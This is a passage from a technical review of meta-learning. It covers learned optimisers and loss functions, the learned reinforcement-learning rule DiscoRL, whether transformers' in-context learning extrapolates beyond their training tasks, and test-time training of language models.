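- **OPEN** is an optimiser with 20 inputs, including the gradient, running averages of past gradients, the depth of the layer and the activity of the neuron. It comes in a recurrent version and a feed-forward version, which has no memory of its own.
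- **No Features** is a simpler feed-forward optimiser that receives only the weight, its gradient and the running averages.

LPO and LPG learn a loss or its targets rather than the optimiser. This doesn't guarantee improvement either, because an agent can follow the gradient of a learned loss exactly and still not earn more reward.

For most of these, Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of finding the rule. The black-box version is a neural network, which they trained by evolution except in the case of LPG. Evolution tries random changes to the network's weights and shifts the weights towards the changes whose agents earned more reward. The researchers also distilled this network by training another, of the same size or half the width, to imitate it. In symbolic distillation, they instead searched for a formula that imitates the network. Finally, they had a language model, OpenAI's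 o3-mini, propose rules as code. It started from a hand-written rule and received the score of each proposal before writing the next.

Meta-training used either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games. The ten test environments were those five, three other simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game. A rule trained on Ant therefore had nine unfamiliar test environments, and one trained on MinAtar had six. The exceptions were LPG, which was trained on small grid mazes and tested on MinAtar, and recurrent OPEN, which was trained only on MinAtar.

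| Learned part | In the training environments | In unfamiliar environments |
|---|---|---|
| LPO | Language-model rules did worst | Language-model rules did best |
| No Features | Language-model rules did best | Language-model rules did best |
| Feed-forward OPEN | Language-model rules and formulas failed | Language-model rules and formulas failed |
| Recurrent OPEN | Black-box network did well | Language-model rule beat the black-box network |
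| LPG | Not compared | Distilled networks had higher average scores than the original |

A simple explanation for the LPO result is that the language model's penalties closely resembled PPO's, and Goldie and colleagues expected such rules to work on a wide range of tasks. The penalties still differed in strength. Once the new policy is 20% more likely than the old one to take a good action, PPO's penalty cancels all the incentive to make that action more likely. The language model's penalty for Ant starts at about the same point but never cancels more than about 60% of that incentive. People developed PPO for many kinds of task, whereas evolution used only one robot or four games, so the evolved penalties plausibly suited those environments better and others worse.

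Recurrent OPEN shows the same pattern. Goldie and colleagues describe the black-box optimiser as strong but overfitted. The language model started its search from Adam, a hand-written optimiser, and found its best rule early. That rule was very similar to Adam, and later attempts to use more of OPEN's inputs did much worse.

The language model's failure on feed-forward OPEN shows that a hand-written starting point is not enough. The model started from plain gradient descent and had a description of all the inputs, but many of its proposals didn't run. Its best rule for Ant multiplies every update by $1-l$, where $l$ runs from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, so the last layer never learns. The rule also divides the update by a measure of the neuron's activity plus 0.0000001, so it multiplies the update by ten million for a neuron that contributes nothing. Goldie and colleagues attribute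 the failure to the number of inputs. The model dates from early 2025, and a newer one might handle the inputs better.

Symbolic distillation produced even clearer examples of rules that receive a gradient but don't descend it. The formula for No Features on Ant always returns a positive number, so every weight moves in the same direction at every step, whatever the sign of its gradient. The formula for feed-forward OPEN on Ant returns about −0.0004 plus a little random noise and doesn't use the current gradient. Both formulas are short enough to read, but they didn't work elsewhere.

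An important weakness of the comparison is that Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each rule only once because of the compute required. They tested each rule with 16 random seeds per environment, but that doesn't show whether a second run of evolution would have found a rule that transfers better.

The language model's optimisers also used a step size tuned separately for each test environment, while the black-box optimisers had to set their own. This is a large advantage, because the tuned step sizes for plain gradient descent ranged from 0.00025 in pole balancing to 1.17 in Space Invaders, a factor of more than 4,000. Tuning could account for much of the language model's lead with No Features and some of it with recurrent OPEN. It can't explain the LPO result in the same way, because LPO replaces only the loss and leaves the agent with a hand-written optimiser tuned for each environment.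 The language model's rules for feed-forward OPEN still did poorly despite the tuning.

### From tiny images to language models

Results from rules trained on one robot or four games reveal little about what much broader meta-training could achieve. The largest early attempt was VeLO, an optimiser that needs no hand-set step size. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) reported in *VeLO* that it trained models more than 16 times faster than Adam with a tuned step size on over 14% of their test tasks. Its meta-training covered image classifiers, autoencoders, recurrent networks and transformers, and took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one month of computation on one of Google's AI chips). *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, a 2023 evaluation, notes that VeLO does need one special input, the total number of steps in the run.

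VeLO's extensive training didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar tasks. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report that VeLO failed to generalise to tasks with more than 600 million parameters. It also stalled at low scores when they used it to train agents on Atari games.

Their own optimiser, Celo2, had far less meta-training, just 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. Its four training tasks were small image classifiers for pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues then used it on much larger jobs:

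- On a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the training tasks, it stayed stable and outperformed a tuned version of AdamW, a common variant of Adam.
- On the ImageNet photographs, it trained a vision transformer for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as any run in meta-training. It reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, although VeLO had seen ImageNet and vision transformers in its own meta-training.
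- On Atari, it roughly matched tuned AdamW.

Celo2 transfers well partly because it learns less than VeLO does. A person sets the step size and its schedule, and the network supplies only a direction. Before the network sees a layer's gradients, Celo2 divides them by their typical size in that layer, and it rescales the network's output in a similar way. The cubic rule shows why this helps. With a single weight, dividing the gradient by its own size always gives 1 or −1, which the rule handles correctly. Rescaling the output and multiplying it by a hand-set step size of 0.1 then moves the slope 0.1 closer to 3 at each step, so it reaches 3 after thirty steps instead of diverging.

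Training on more varied tasks also helped. Moudgil and colleagues randomly rescaled the weights of the small classifiers during meta-training, which changes the gradients that the rule receives. Leaving out this weight rescaling raised the final loss on a language model with 30 million parameters from 3.81 to 4.42, while leaving out the rescaling of the output raised it only to 3.96.

It is less clear how much of Celo2's success comes from the learned part. Like the hand-written optimiser Muon, Celo2 orthogonalises its updates, which evens out their strength in different directions. One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in orthogonalising the output of a learned network instead of an average of past gradients. On a language model with 124 million parameters, their final losses were 3.3559 and 3.3564. This version of Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the learned network made almost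 no difference by the end. Moudgil and colleagues also tried seven step sizes for Celo2 on most tasks and reported the best result, so it received some of the same help as the language model's optimisers in Goldie and colleagues' tests.

Other recent optimisers handle long runs too. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports an optimiser that was trained on runs of 160 steps and worked on unfamiliar language tasks for 100,000 steps. It also beat Adam on a vision transformer. In its main language tests, however, another optimiser updated the input and output layers.

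Designers can't easily tell in advance which rules will transfer this far. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) varied how often meta-training resumed existing runs. Infrequent resuming gave the best results on a medium-sized image task used as an intermediate test, but more frequent resuming gave better results on a language model with 124 million parameters. Choosing the frequency that worked best on the image task would therefore have produced a worse optimiser for the language model.

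### A rule discovered on Atari

The broadest test in reinforcement learning is of DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) developed at Google DeepMind. In DiscoRL, a network defines the loss for an agent's policy and for a set of extra predictions with no predefined meaning. During meta-training, many agents use the same network to learn in different environments, and the outer loop adjusts the network so that they learn better. Only the network carries over to a new environment, where a fresh agent uses it to learn.

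The first version of DiscoRL, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it on two collections it had not been trained on, ProcGen (randomly generated games) and DMLab-30 (30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds). They then added both to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested the two versions on a survival game, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks and worked in environments with very different observations and actions. It also improved as the number and variety of training environments increased.

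This transfer is much better than Goldie and colleagues saw with networks trained on one robot or four games, likely in part because the training environments were more varied. The comparison is loose, since the two projects also differ in computing power and in what they learn. VeLO trained on a wide range of tasks and still failed on larger models, which suggests that variety helps most when it covers the ways in which new tasks differ. Atari games differ a lot in what the agent sees and does, but VeLO's training apparently included too few tasks at the scale of large language models.

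None of these large tests measures quick adaptation. The optimisers and DiscoRL train a network from scratch over thousands of steps or more, with plenty of data, while MAML and RL² are meant to learn from a few examples or episodes. The results show that a learned rule can work far outside its training distribution, but they don't show that it would fit an unfamiliar curve from five points.

### Accepting only steps that pass a test

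Designers can also build stability into the rule. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) found that this improved results on tasks both inside and outside the training distribution. Its reasoning comes from convex problems, and it warns that training a neural network may not resemble one. *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) reports that, even on convex problems, learned step sizes can be well above the range that classically guarantees convergence, so its method switches permanently to a safe step size if the loss jumps.

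A stricter safeguard tests every learned step against an ordinary gradient step. Vítků and colleagues compute both, measure the loss after each and keep the one with the lower loss. With the cubic rule, a slope of 3 and a gradient step size of 0.1, the method takes the gradient step three times, until the error is small enough for the learned rule to work. The error then falls below 0.001 at the seventh step, whereas gradient descent alone needs 76 steps. Vítků and colleagues prove that the combined method converges to the lowest point of any smooth, strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) if the gradient step size is suitable. For other losses, they claim only that it converges to a local minimum. The guarantee doesn't depend on the learned rule or the tasks it was trained on, so it restores the kind of consistency gradient descent has. However,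 it requires an accurate comparison of the losses. For neural networks, Vítků and colleagues let each optimiser take ten steps, to allow for the initial climb, and then estimated the losses from ten small batches of data. On one unfamiliar dataset, the guarded optimiser began to diverge after about 20,000 steps, and they suspect that the difference between the two losses had become smaller than the noise in the estimates.

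## Can a transformer learn an inner algorithm that extrapolates?

A transformer that learns in context has no hand-written step in its inner loop. Its outer loop could produce a procedure that works only for the training tasks, or a general one such as least squares. Least squares picks the linear function with the smallest total squared error on the examples, and it works for any slope. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced the usual test bed in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, where they trained transformers on linear functions and compared them with least squares. The two did about equally well on new functions from the training distribution, but this result doesn't show how the transformers perform outside that distribution.

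### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how much of the task space the training tasks cover. Each task is a linear function of ten inputs,

$$y=w\cdot x+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise, which is zero in the main experiment. The list of ten weights, $w$, always has length 1, so each task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The transformer reads a sequence of 50 examples and predicts each label from the examples before it.

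The training tasks come from a cap of the sphere, the set of points within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed pole. On a globe, a 15° cap would cover the area around the North Pole, a 90° cap the northern hemisphere, and a 180° cap the whole surface. Goddard and colleagues trained twelve models, with $\phi$ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each one on tasks from narrow bands all the way to the opposite pole.

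Models with $\phi$ below about 120° did well only inside their own cap. Above about 120°, they did about equally well over the whole sphere, including the part that training had left out. In ten dimensions most of a sphere lies near its equator, so a cap of 120° already covers about 94% of it. But covered area can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75%. Using two or three layers instead of ten didn't move it either. The kind of task did:

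| Setting | Half-angle above which models generalised |
|---|---|
| Linear functions, no noise | About 120° |
| Linear functions, noise of variance 0.25 | About 135° |
| Two-class problems | About 135° |
| Small ReLU networks, all 12 weights from one sphere | About 60° |
| Small ReLU networks, a separate sphere for each layer's weights | About 135° |
| Linear functions, with inputs instead of tasks confined to a cap | About 105°, with more scatter |

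Models trained on caps of about 45° or more also handled weight vectors with length less than 1. Goddard and colleagues don't claim that the models handled vectors longer than 1, which would correspond to a sine curve of amplitude 8.

In the main experiment, every training sequence had a fresh task, which makes about 7.4 million tasks per model. To see how much this number matters, Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models, four for each combination of twelve angles and ten task counts from 4 to 2,048. They counted an error as low if it was under 1% of the largest possible error, and found three regimes:

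- **Too few tasks.** The model memorised its training tasks and failed on new ones even inside the cap. Wider caps needed more tasks.
- **Enough tasks, but too narrow a cap.** The model learned new tasks inside the cap and failed outside it.
- **Enough tasks from a wide enough cap.** The model learned new tasks anywhere on the sphere.

So 2,048 tasks from a narrow cap don't produce a general learner, because they are all too similar.

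### What a general procedure costs

Specialised models have an advantage when examples are scarce. A model trained on a 15° cap can use the pole as its estimate before it has seen any examples, with a mean squared error of at most 0.07. Least squares normally starts from zero, so its error is 1 with no examples and still 0.5 on average after five. Goddard and colleagues' specialised models beat least squares on short contexts inside the cap, but on long contexts the 15° model did worse than least squares. The general models performed much like least squares, except that their error never reached exactly zero, whereas that of least squares does after ten noise-free examples.

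For tasks outside the cap, the natural comparison is with an exact Bayesian learner, which can only infer tasks that its prior allows. Even with many examples of a task at the opposite pole, it converges to the nearest task inside the cap.

| Half-angle of the cap | Angle from the opposite pole to the nearest training task | Bayesian learner's error at the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 135° | 3.41 |
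| 90° | 90° | 2.00 |
| 120° | 60° | 1.00 |
| 135° | 45° | 0.59 |
| 165° | 15° | 0.07 |

A Bayesian learner with a 120° cap does no better than a learner that always answers zero, which has an error of 1. The transformers did better than the Bayesian learner near the opposite pole with caps from about 45° upwards, well below the cap size at which they became fully general. Goddard and colleagues conclude that the transformers could do this only because they had not learned the Bayesian solution for their training tasks.

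That failure probably occurs because the training loss barely penalises it. Ten noise-free examples determine all ten weights, so with ten or more, least squares and the Bayesian learner both make no error on the training tasks. The Bayesian learner does better only with fewer examples, and its advantage is small when the cap is wide. Noise keeps the prior useful for more examples, which fits the higher threshold in the noisy experiment. But this reasoning doesn't predict where the threshold lies. Guessing the average task in a 120° cap removes about 6% of the initial error in three dimensions and only about 0.1% in ten, yet the threshold was the same in both. Goddard and colleagues leave an analytic theory to later work.

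Gradient descent on a linear model would solve every task on the sphere, however wide the cap, because whoever chose the model built in the assumption that the tasks are linear. The transformer had to learn this from its training tasks, and it did when the cap was wide enough. These results therefore don't show that the transformer is better than gradient-based learners.

### Gradient descent in a forward pass

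If a transformer can learn a general procedure, it might be gradient descent itself. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out a gradient step in its forward pass, the ordinary computation from input to output. For a linear model that starts with all weights at zero, one step of size $\eta$ on the squared error of $N$ examples gives the prediction

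$$\hat y^{*}=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x^{*}).$$

Attention has the same form. It compares the test input $x^{*}$ with each earlier input $x_i$, then adds up the labels $y_i$, each weighted by how well its input matches. Von Oswald and colleagues only had to drop the softmax, which normally turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer on random linear functions with ten inputs and ten examples. Its weights matched their construction, after allowing for rescalings that don't change the output, and its step size was the one that reduced the error most on average. Deeper stacks of these layers behaved like several steps of gradient descent with a correction for the curvature of the loss. They call the trained transformers mesa-optimizers, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because the transformers fit a model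 to data inside the forward pass. They proposed that in-context learning in general works this way, but expected their results on simplified layers to explain only a limited part of it.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) reached a similar view with a more complicated construction. Their trained transformers behaved like gradient descent, least squares or ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), depending on the network's depth and the noise in the data. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that matching an algorithm's predictions doesn't prove that training found the weights in the construction.

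Other researchers dispute that the learned procedure is gradient descent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that transformers' mean squared error stopped falling at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude above what gradient descent reaches. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) cautions that a standard transformer may not learn an algorithm even if its architecture can express it. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives hand-chosen weights for a transformer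 that computes the exact least-squares formula, but these don't show what training would find.

The most direct challenge comes from *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025). Each sequence had 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs, and during training every input lay in the same 10-dimensional subspace. The transformer did well on new functions with inputs from that subspace, but its error rose sharply when the inputs were orthogonal to it, although least squares works equally well on both. When Hill and colleagues mixed the two kinds of input, the error rose gradually with the part outside the training subspace. They got similar results when they restricted the functions' weights to a subspace instead of the inputs.

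Hill and colleagues also tested the simple explanation that the transformer runs least squares on the familiar part of each input and ignores the rest. The transformer's errors didn't match that method's.

They also found that the transformer was several orders of magnitude less accurate than least squares on familiar inputs, once it had enough examples to determine the answer. This is weaker evidence than the failure on unfamiliar inputs, because least squares is exact on noise-free data apart from rounding errors, and almost any learned approximation would look inaccurate by comparison. The failure on unfamiliar inputs rules out ordinary least squares and plain gradient descent as descriptions of what the transformer does, although a gradient step with some learned parts could still fail in this way.

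### Why a match on training tasks guarantees little

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, analysed exactly such a step. They studied a single attention layer without softmax, trained to the best possible weights on linear functions. Its estimate of a new function's weights from $m$ examples is

$$\hat w = A\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,x_i,$$

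which is one gradient step from zero, followed by a matrix $A$ that the outer loop learned. With plain gradient descent, $A$ would only set the step size. Here it also contains what the layer learned about the training tasks.

For example, suppose there are two inputs and only the first matters in every training task, so $w=(a,0)$. The step's estimate of the second weight is then pure sampling error, and the best $A$ deletes it. On the training tasks this looks like an improved version of gradient descent. But if a new function's weight vector has length 1 and points at an angle $\theta$ from the first axis, the layer's squared error with unlimited examples is $\sin^2\theta$, which is 0.25 at 30°, 0.75 at 60° and 1 at 90°. More examples don't help, because $A$ deletes the information they carry about the second weight.

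Suppose instead that half the training tasks use only the first input and half use only the second. Then $A$ has to keep both weights, so the layer can also learn any mixture of the two, though training never included a mixture. Kwon and colleagues proved a general version of this result for tasks drawn from two subspaces and extended it to more than two. They suspect this effect explains much of the apparent extrapolation in earlier work, where the test tasks were combinations of the training tasks.

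For the two-input case without noise, the guarantee gives an error below 0.01 if the training and test sequences have more than 297 examples, while least squares needs only two. The bound may be loose, but a single gradient step does use data inefficiently.

Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern on curves when they trained GPT-2, a standard transformer architecture, from scratch. When they trained it only on multiples of $\cos\pi x$, its predictions got worse as they mixed $\cos 2\pi x$ and $\cos 3\pi x$ into the test curves. When they trained it on multiples of all three functions, but never on mixtures, it predicted every mixture with negligible error.

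This theory explains Hill and colleagues' result better than Goddard and colleagues'. Hill and colleagues' training left out ten directions, so nothing taught the transformer to use them. In Goddard and colleagues' experiments, even a 15° cap includes tasks that differ in all ten directions, so combinations of them can produce every task on the sphere, yet models trained on narrow caps still failed. The likely reason is that Kwon and colleagues' tasks are symmetric, with $w$ and $-w$ equally common, whereas the tasks in a narrow cap all point nearly the same way, so a transformer trained on them can gain by assuming that direction.

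Changing the scale of the inputs also makes the layer's weight estimates wrong. Suppose the training inputs have variance 1 and examples are plentiful, so the best step size is 1. If the test inputs are twice as large, the sum in the formula is four times as large, and the layer overestimates every weight by a factor of four. At three times the scale, the factor is nine. von Oswald and colleagues found that their trained layer had the same loss as gradient descent on rescaled inputs, but they kept the step size of gradient descent fixed. The two match on large inputs because both overshoot.

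An engineer could choose a smaller step for explicit gradient descent but not for the transformer, because the transformer's step size is part of its fixed weights. This is true even if the transformer computes the same numbers as gradient descent on every training task.

### New kinds of function

The tests so far used linear functions or functions built from familiar parts. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead trained one transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on linear functions, another on quadratic functions and a third on small ReLU networks with 20 inputs, then tested each on the other two kinds of function.

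Given enough examples, each transformer did about as well as a model from its training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. The one trained on linear functions treated every new task as linear. Its error spiked at 20 examples, as a linear model's error does when it has as many examples as weights and the data aren't linear. Training on more functions of the same kind did not help.

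A linear fit is nearly useless for quadratics here. Wang and colleagues draw their inputs from a bell curve centred on zero, where $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated, so the best linear function captures none of the variation in the labels. With more examples, the transformer gets closer to that function. Gradient descent on a linear model has the same problem. To do better, a learner needs a model that can represent quadratics, and an engineer can give gradient descent such a model without repeating the meta-training.

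Wang and colleagues also tested transformers trained on several kinds of function. On an unfamiliar task, these tended to use whichever familiar kind had the lowest error. Broader training therefore gives a transformer more kinds of function to choose from, but in these tests it still relied on the kinds it had seen in training.

More varied training can help or hurt, depending on how well the training and test tasks align. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) found this in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* by deriving an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer. In the two-input example, a layer trained on both kinds of task has to keep the sampling error in the second weight, so a layer that specializes in the first input is more accurate if the test tasks use only that input.

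Theory gives firmer guarantees for milder changes. Wakayama and Suzuki's guarantee covers only changes in the inputs, while the one in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) also covers certain changes in the tasks. For larger changes, *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a general theory as still "elusive".

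### From toy functions to language models

In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to classify images in context, using 30 small datasets from ten domains such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. They left out one domain at a time and tested on it. Training on this varied collection worked as well as training on a single large dataset, and sometimes better. But a separate network, already trained on ImageNet photographs, first turned each image into features, so some of the excluded domains, such as large animals, were unfamiliar to the transformer but not to the system as a whole.

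The main difficulty with language models is that nobody can say exactly which tasks their training left out. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes learning a new task in context from recovering one from training, and a good score alone doesn't show which happened. A popular demonstration replaces the labels "positive" and "negative" with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Language models can still sort the examples correctly, which looks like learning something new.

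Wang and colleagues built an artificial version of this task. The transformer had to compute a linear function of the input, then find an earlier example with a similar value and copy its label. When training used a wide enough range of labels, the transformer could handle labels it had never seen. When the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, it failed even though the correct label was there to copy. Its success with new labels therefore depended mostly on the underlying function being familiar from training.

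They also tested Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, on a task it had probably never seen. The inputs were words from the model's vocabulary, and a random linear rule applied to the model's internal representation of each word gave the word one of ten labels. Accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. The model did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the same word and repeat its label. A GPT-2 model that they trained on the task learned to solve it, so a transformer can do the task. Still, such a rule would mean nothing to a human reader, and a small, old model's failure on it is weak evidence about how current models handle unfamiliar tasks that people would give them.

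Newer results are hard to interpret because tasks labelled out-of-distribution may not be unfamiliar to the models being tested. In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on two groups of tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language problems, with one group labelled in-distribution and the other out-of-distribution. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 80% on the first group and 74% on the second, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 85% and 84%. But the small model Qwen3-4B scored 29% and 53%, and two other small models also did better on the second group. The labels seem to reflect the tasks used to train the team's own method, so they don't identify tasks that are unfamiliar to language models in general.

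The same experiments included a controlled change in training. Meta-training Qwen3-4B to answer directly from examples lowered its score on the second group from 53% to 29%. Training it instead to write a general rule from the examples, which a frozen copy of the model then applied, raised the score to 63%. Asking the untrained model to write a rule first lowered the score to 38%, so the gain depended on training the model to find rules that worked on new questions.

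## Does adding gradient steps at test time repair a black-box learner?

A transformer that learns in context keeps its weights fixed, but an engineer can update them for a new task, as Xiong and colleagues did with the recurrent agents RL² and VariBAD. Test-time training does this for language models and similar networks, updating some of the weights by gradient descent on data from the task before the network makes its prediction. This often raises accuracy substantially, but it is less clear whether the updates help because the task is unfamiliar or whether any extra training or computation would help as much.

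### Practice problems from the task's own examples

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for tasks with a few labelled examples. Suppose a task has four labelled examples and a fifth input with no label.

1. Hold out one example and put the other three in the prompt. This makes a small practice problem with a known answer. Holding out each example in turn gives four problems.
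2. Make more problems by shuffling the order of the examples. If the inputs are grids, also rotate, mirror or recolour every grid in a problem.
3. Run a few gradient steps that make the correct answers more likely. Only an adapter changes, which is a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen network.
4. Put all four examples in the prompt and let the updated network predict the fifth label in context.
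5. Discard the adapter before the next task.

With a single gradient step, the update to the black-box learner $g$ is

$$\phi'=\phi-\alpha\nabla_{\phi}\sum_j\mathcal{L}\big(y_j,\ g(\mathcal{D}_{-j},x_j;\phi)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{-j}$ is the task's data without example $j$. The prediction is then $g(\mathcal{D},x^{*};\phi')$. The network still learns in context, but the gradient step has adjusted how it does so.

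Gradient steps at test time closely resemble MAML's inner loop, but the starting weights weren't trained for them. A language model is normally trained to minimise its error before any test-time update, so its weights may be a poor starting point.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, compared two kinds of starting weights in a toy language model. They removed the model's attention layers, so it could remember earlier words only by updating its weights as it read. With ordinary starting weights, the updates improved its predictions only slightly. With starting weights trained as in MAML, it predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

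### Grid puzzles and language tasks

Akyürek and colleagues' first test used ARC, a collection of puzzles that each show two to seven pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns every input grid into its output grid, and the solver has two attempts at the output for a new input. They first fine-tuned Llama models on synthetic puzzles, some of them new versions of ARC's own training puzzles. On the 400 public validation puzzles, weight updates at test time and a voting procedure together raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1%. In the voting procedure, the model answered several rotated and reflected versions of each puzzle and submitted its two most common answers. The weight updates therefore account for only part of the increase.

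The ablations used a model with 1 billion parameters and 80 of the puzzles. Without the updates, the model solved about a sixth as many puzzles as it did with the full method.

| Version of test-time training | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No loss on the answers inside the prompt | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Plain input-output pairs instead of practice problems | 18 |
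| No rotations or other transformations | 13 |

(The paper prints some of these numbers as percentages, but the drops it reports make sense only if the numbers are counts.) The transformations mattered most. They rely on a person's knowledge that an ARC puzzle normally remains valid after a rotation or a change of colours, and few kinds of task have a similar rule.

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language and logic tasks, gives a cleaner comparison because Akyürek and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without preliminary fine-tuning, transformations or voting. They had ten examples for each task.

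| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 40.9% |
| Ten examples in the prompt, fixed weights | 50.5% |
| Updates on plain input-output pairs | 51.5% |
| Updates on practice problems, no loss on answers inside the prompt | 54.4% |
| Updates on one prompt, with no shuffling | 55.7% |
| Full method | 57.8% |

Gradient steps on plain input-output pairs, which MAML's inner loop normally uses, added only one point. Most of the gain came when the updates trained the model to use a prompt.

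The gain also varied a lot from task to task. Accuracy rose by at least two points on 12 tasks and fell by at least two on two others. Dyck Languages, a bracket-matching task, had one of the biggest gains. The biggest loss was on Boolean Expressions, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the updates help most on unfamiliar tasks with a regular structure, but they leave the question open.

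Llama may have seen some of these tasks in training, because both benchmarks are public. An ensemble of test-time training and program-writing models scored about 62% on the public ARC puzzles but 47.5% on a hidden set. Akyürek and colleagues think the hidden puzzles may be less like the training data. They also tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles, which could explain part of the gap.

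### One gradient step in theory

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, calculated how the gain depends on the mismatch between training and test tasks. Their network is a single attention layer without softmax, which predicts

$$\hat y^{*}=x^{*\top}W X^{\top}y.$$

Here $X$ and $y$ hold the inputs and labels of the $n$ examples in the prompt, and $W$ is a matrix learned in pretraining. Every task is a linear function of $d$ inputs with weights $\beta$. At test time, one gradient step on $k$ further labelled examples updates $W$. The main results assume noiseless labels, large $n$ and $d$, and the best possible step size.

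Before the step, the layer's mean squared error is about $A+B$. The step reduces it by about

$$\frac{k}{k+d}\cdot\frac{A^2}{A+B}.$$

- $A=\beta^{\top}(I-nW)^2\beta$ measures the mismatch. It is large if $W$ suppresses the inputs that the new task depends on.
- $B=n\|\beta\|^2\|W\|_F^2$ is the error caused by the randomness of a finite prompt, where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$.

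With $B$ fixed, a larger mismatch means a larger gain. For example, suppose only the first half of the inputs matter in the pretraining tasks, the prompt has as many examples as there are inputs ($n=d$), and $\beta$ has length 1. The formulas then give the errors below. The first column is the share of $\beta$'s squared length that falls on the second half of the inputs.

| Share on untrained inputs | Error before the step | After the step, $k=d$ | After the step, unlimited $k$ | Starting from $W=0$ is better when |
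|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 | $k>2.25d$ |
| Half | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.38 | $k>0.58d$ |
| All | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.40 | always |

An untrained layer, with $W=0$, has an error of 1 before the step, 0.50 after a step with $k=d$, and almost 0 after a step with unlimited $k$. So the step repairs the pretrained layer, most of all when the task is least familiar. But on a completely unfamiliar task, the pretrained weights are a worse starting point than zeros, because one gradient step only adds a rank-1 matrix to $W$. That is enough to store one new task in an empty layer, but not to undo everything the layer learned in pretraining.

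Gozeten and colleagues saw a similar crossover in a multilayer GPT-2 model. They pretrained it on linear functions and then changed which inputs mattered most. The pretrained model did better when there were few examples for the gradient updates, and a randomly initialised one did better when there were many. MAML's starting weights involve the same trade-off.

The theory also shows why the step size is hard to set. The best value is

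$$\eta^{*}\approx\frac{A}{2(k+d)\,n^2\,\|\beta\|^2\,(A+B)},$$

which depends on the unknown task. If the new task's weights are twice as large as expected, the best step is a quarter of the size. In their tests with several steps, the step size had to shrink after each one for the loss to keep falling, and the later steps added little.

They also tried test-time training on TabPFN, a transformer that classifies rows of a data table in context. After updates on 1,000 labelled rows, the model came close to its original 1,000-row accuracy with only 200 rows in its prompt. Predictions then take less compute, but the method still needs all 1,000 labels for the updates.

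### Optimisers built into the layers

Designers can also build the update into the network, so that the outer loop trains everything around it. In one common kind of test-time-training layer, learned matrices turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into three vectors, called a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The layer contains a small network $f$ whose "fast" weights $\theta$ change while it reads. For each token or group of tokens, it takes a gradient step on

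$$\|f_{\theta}(k)-v\|^2$$

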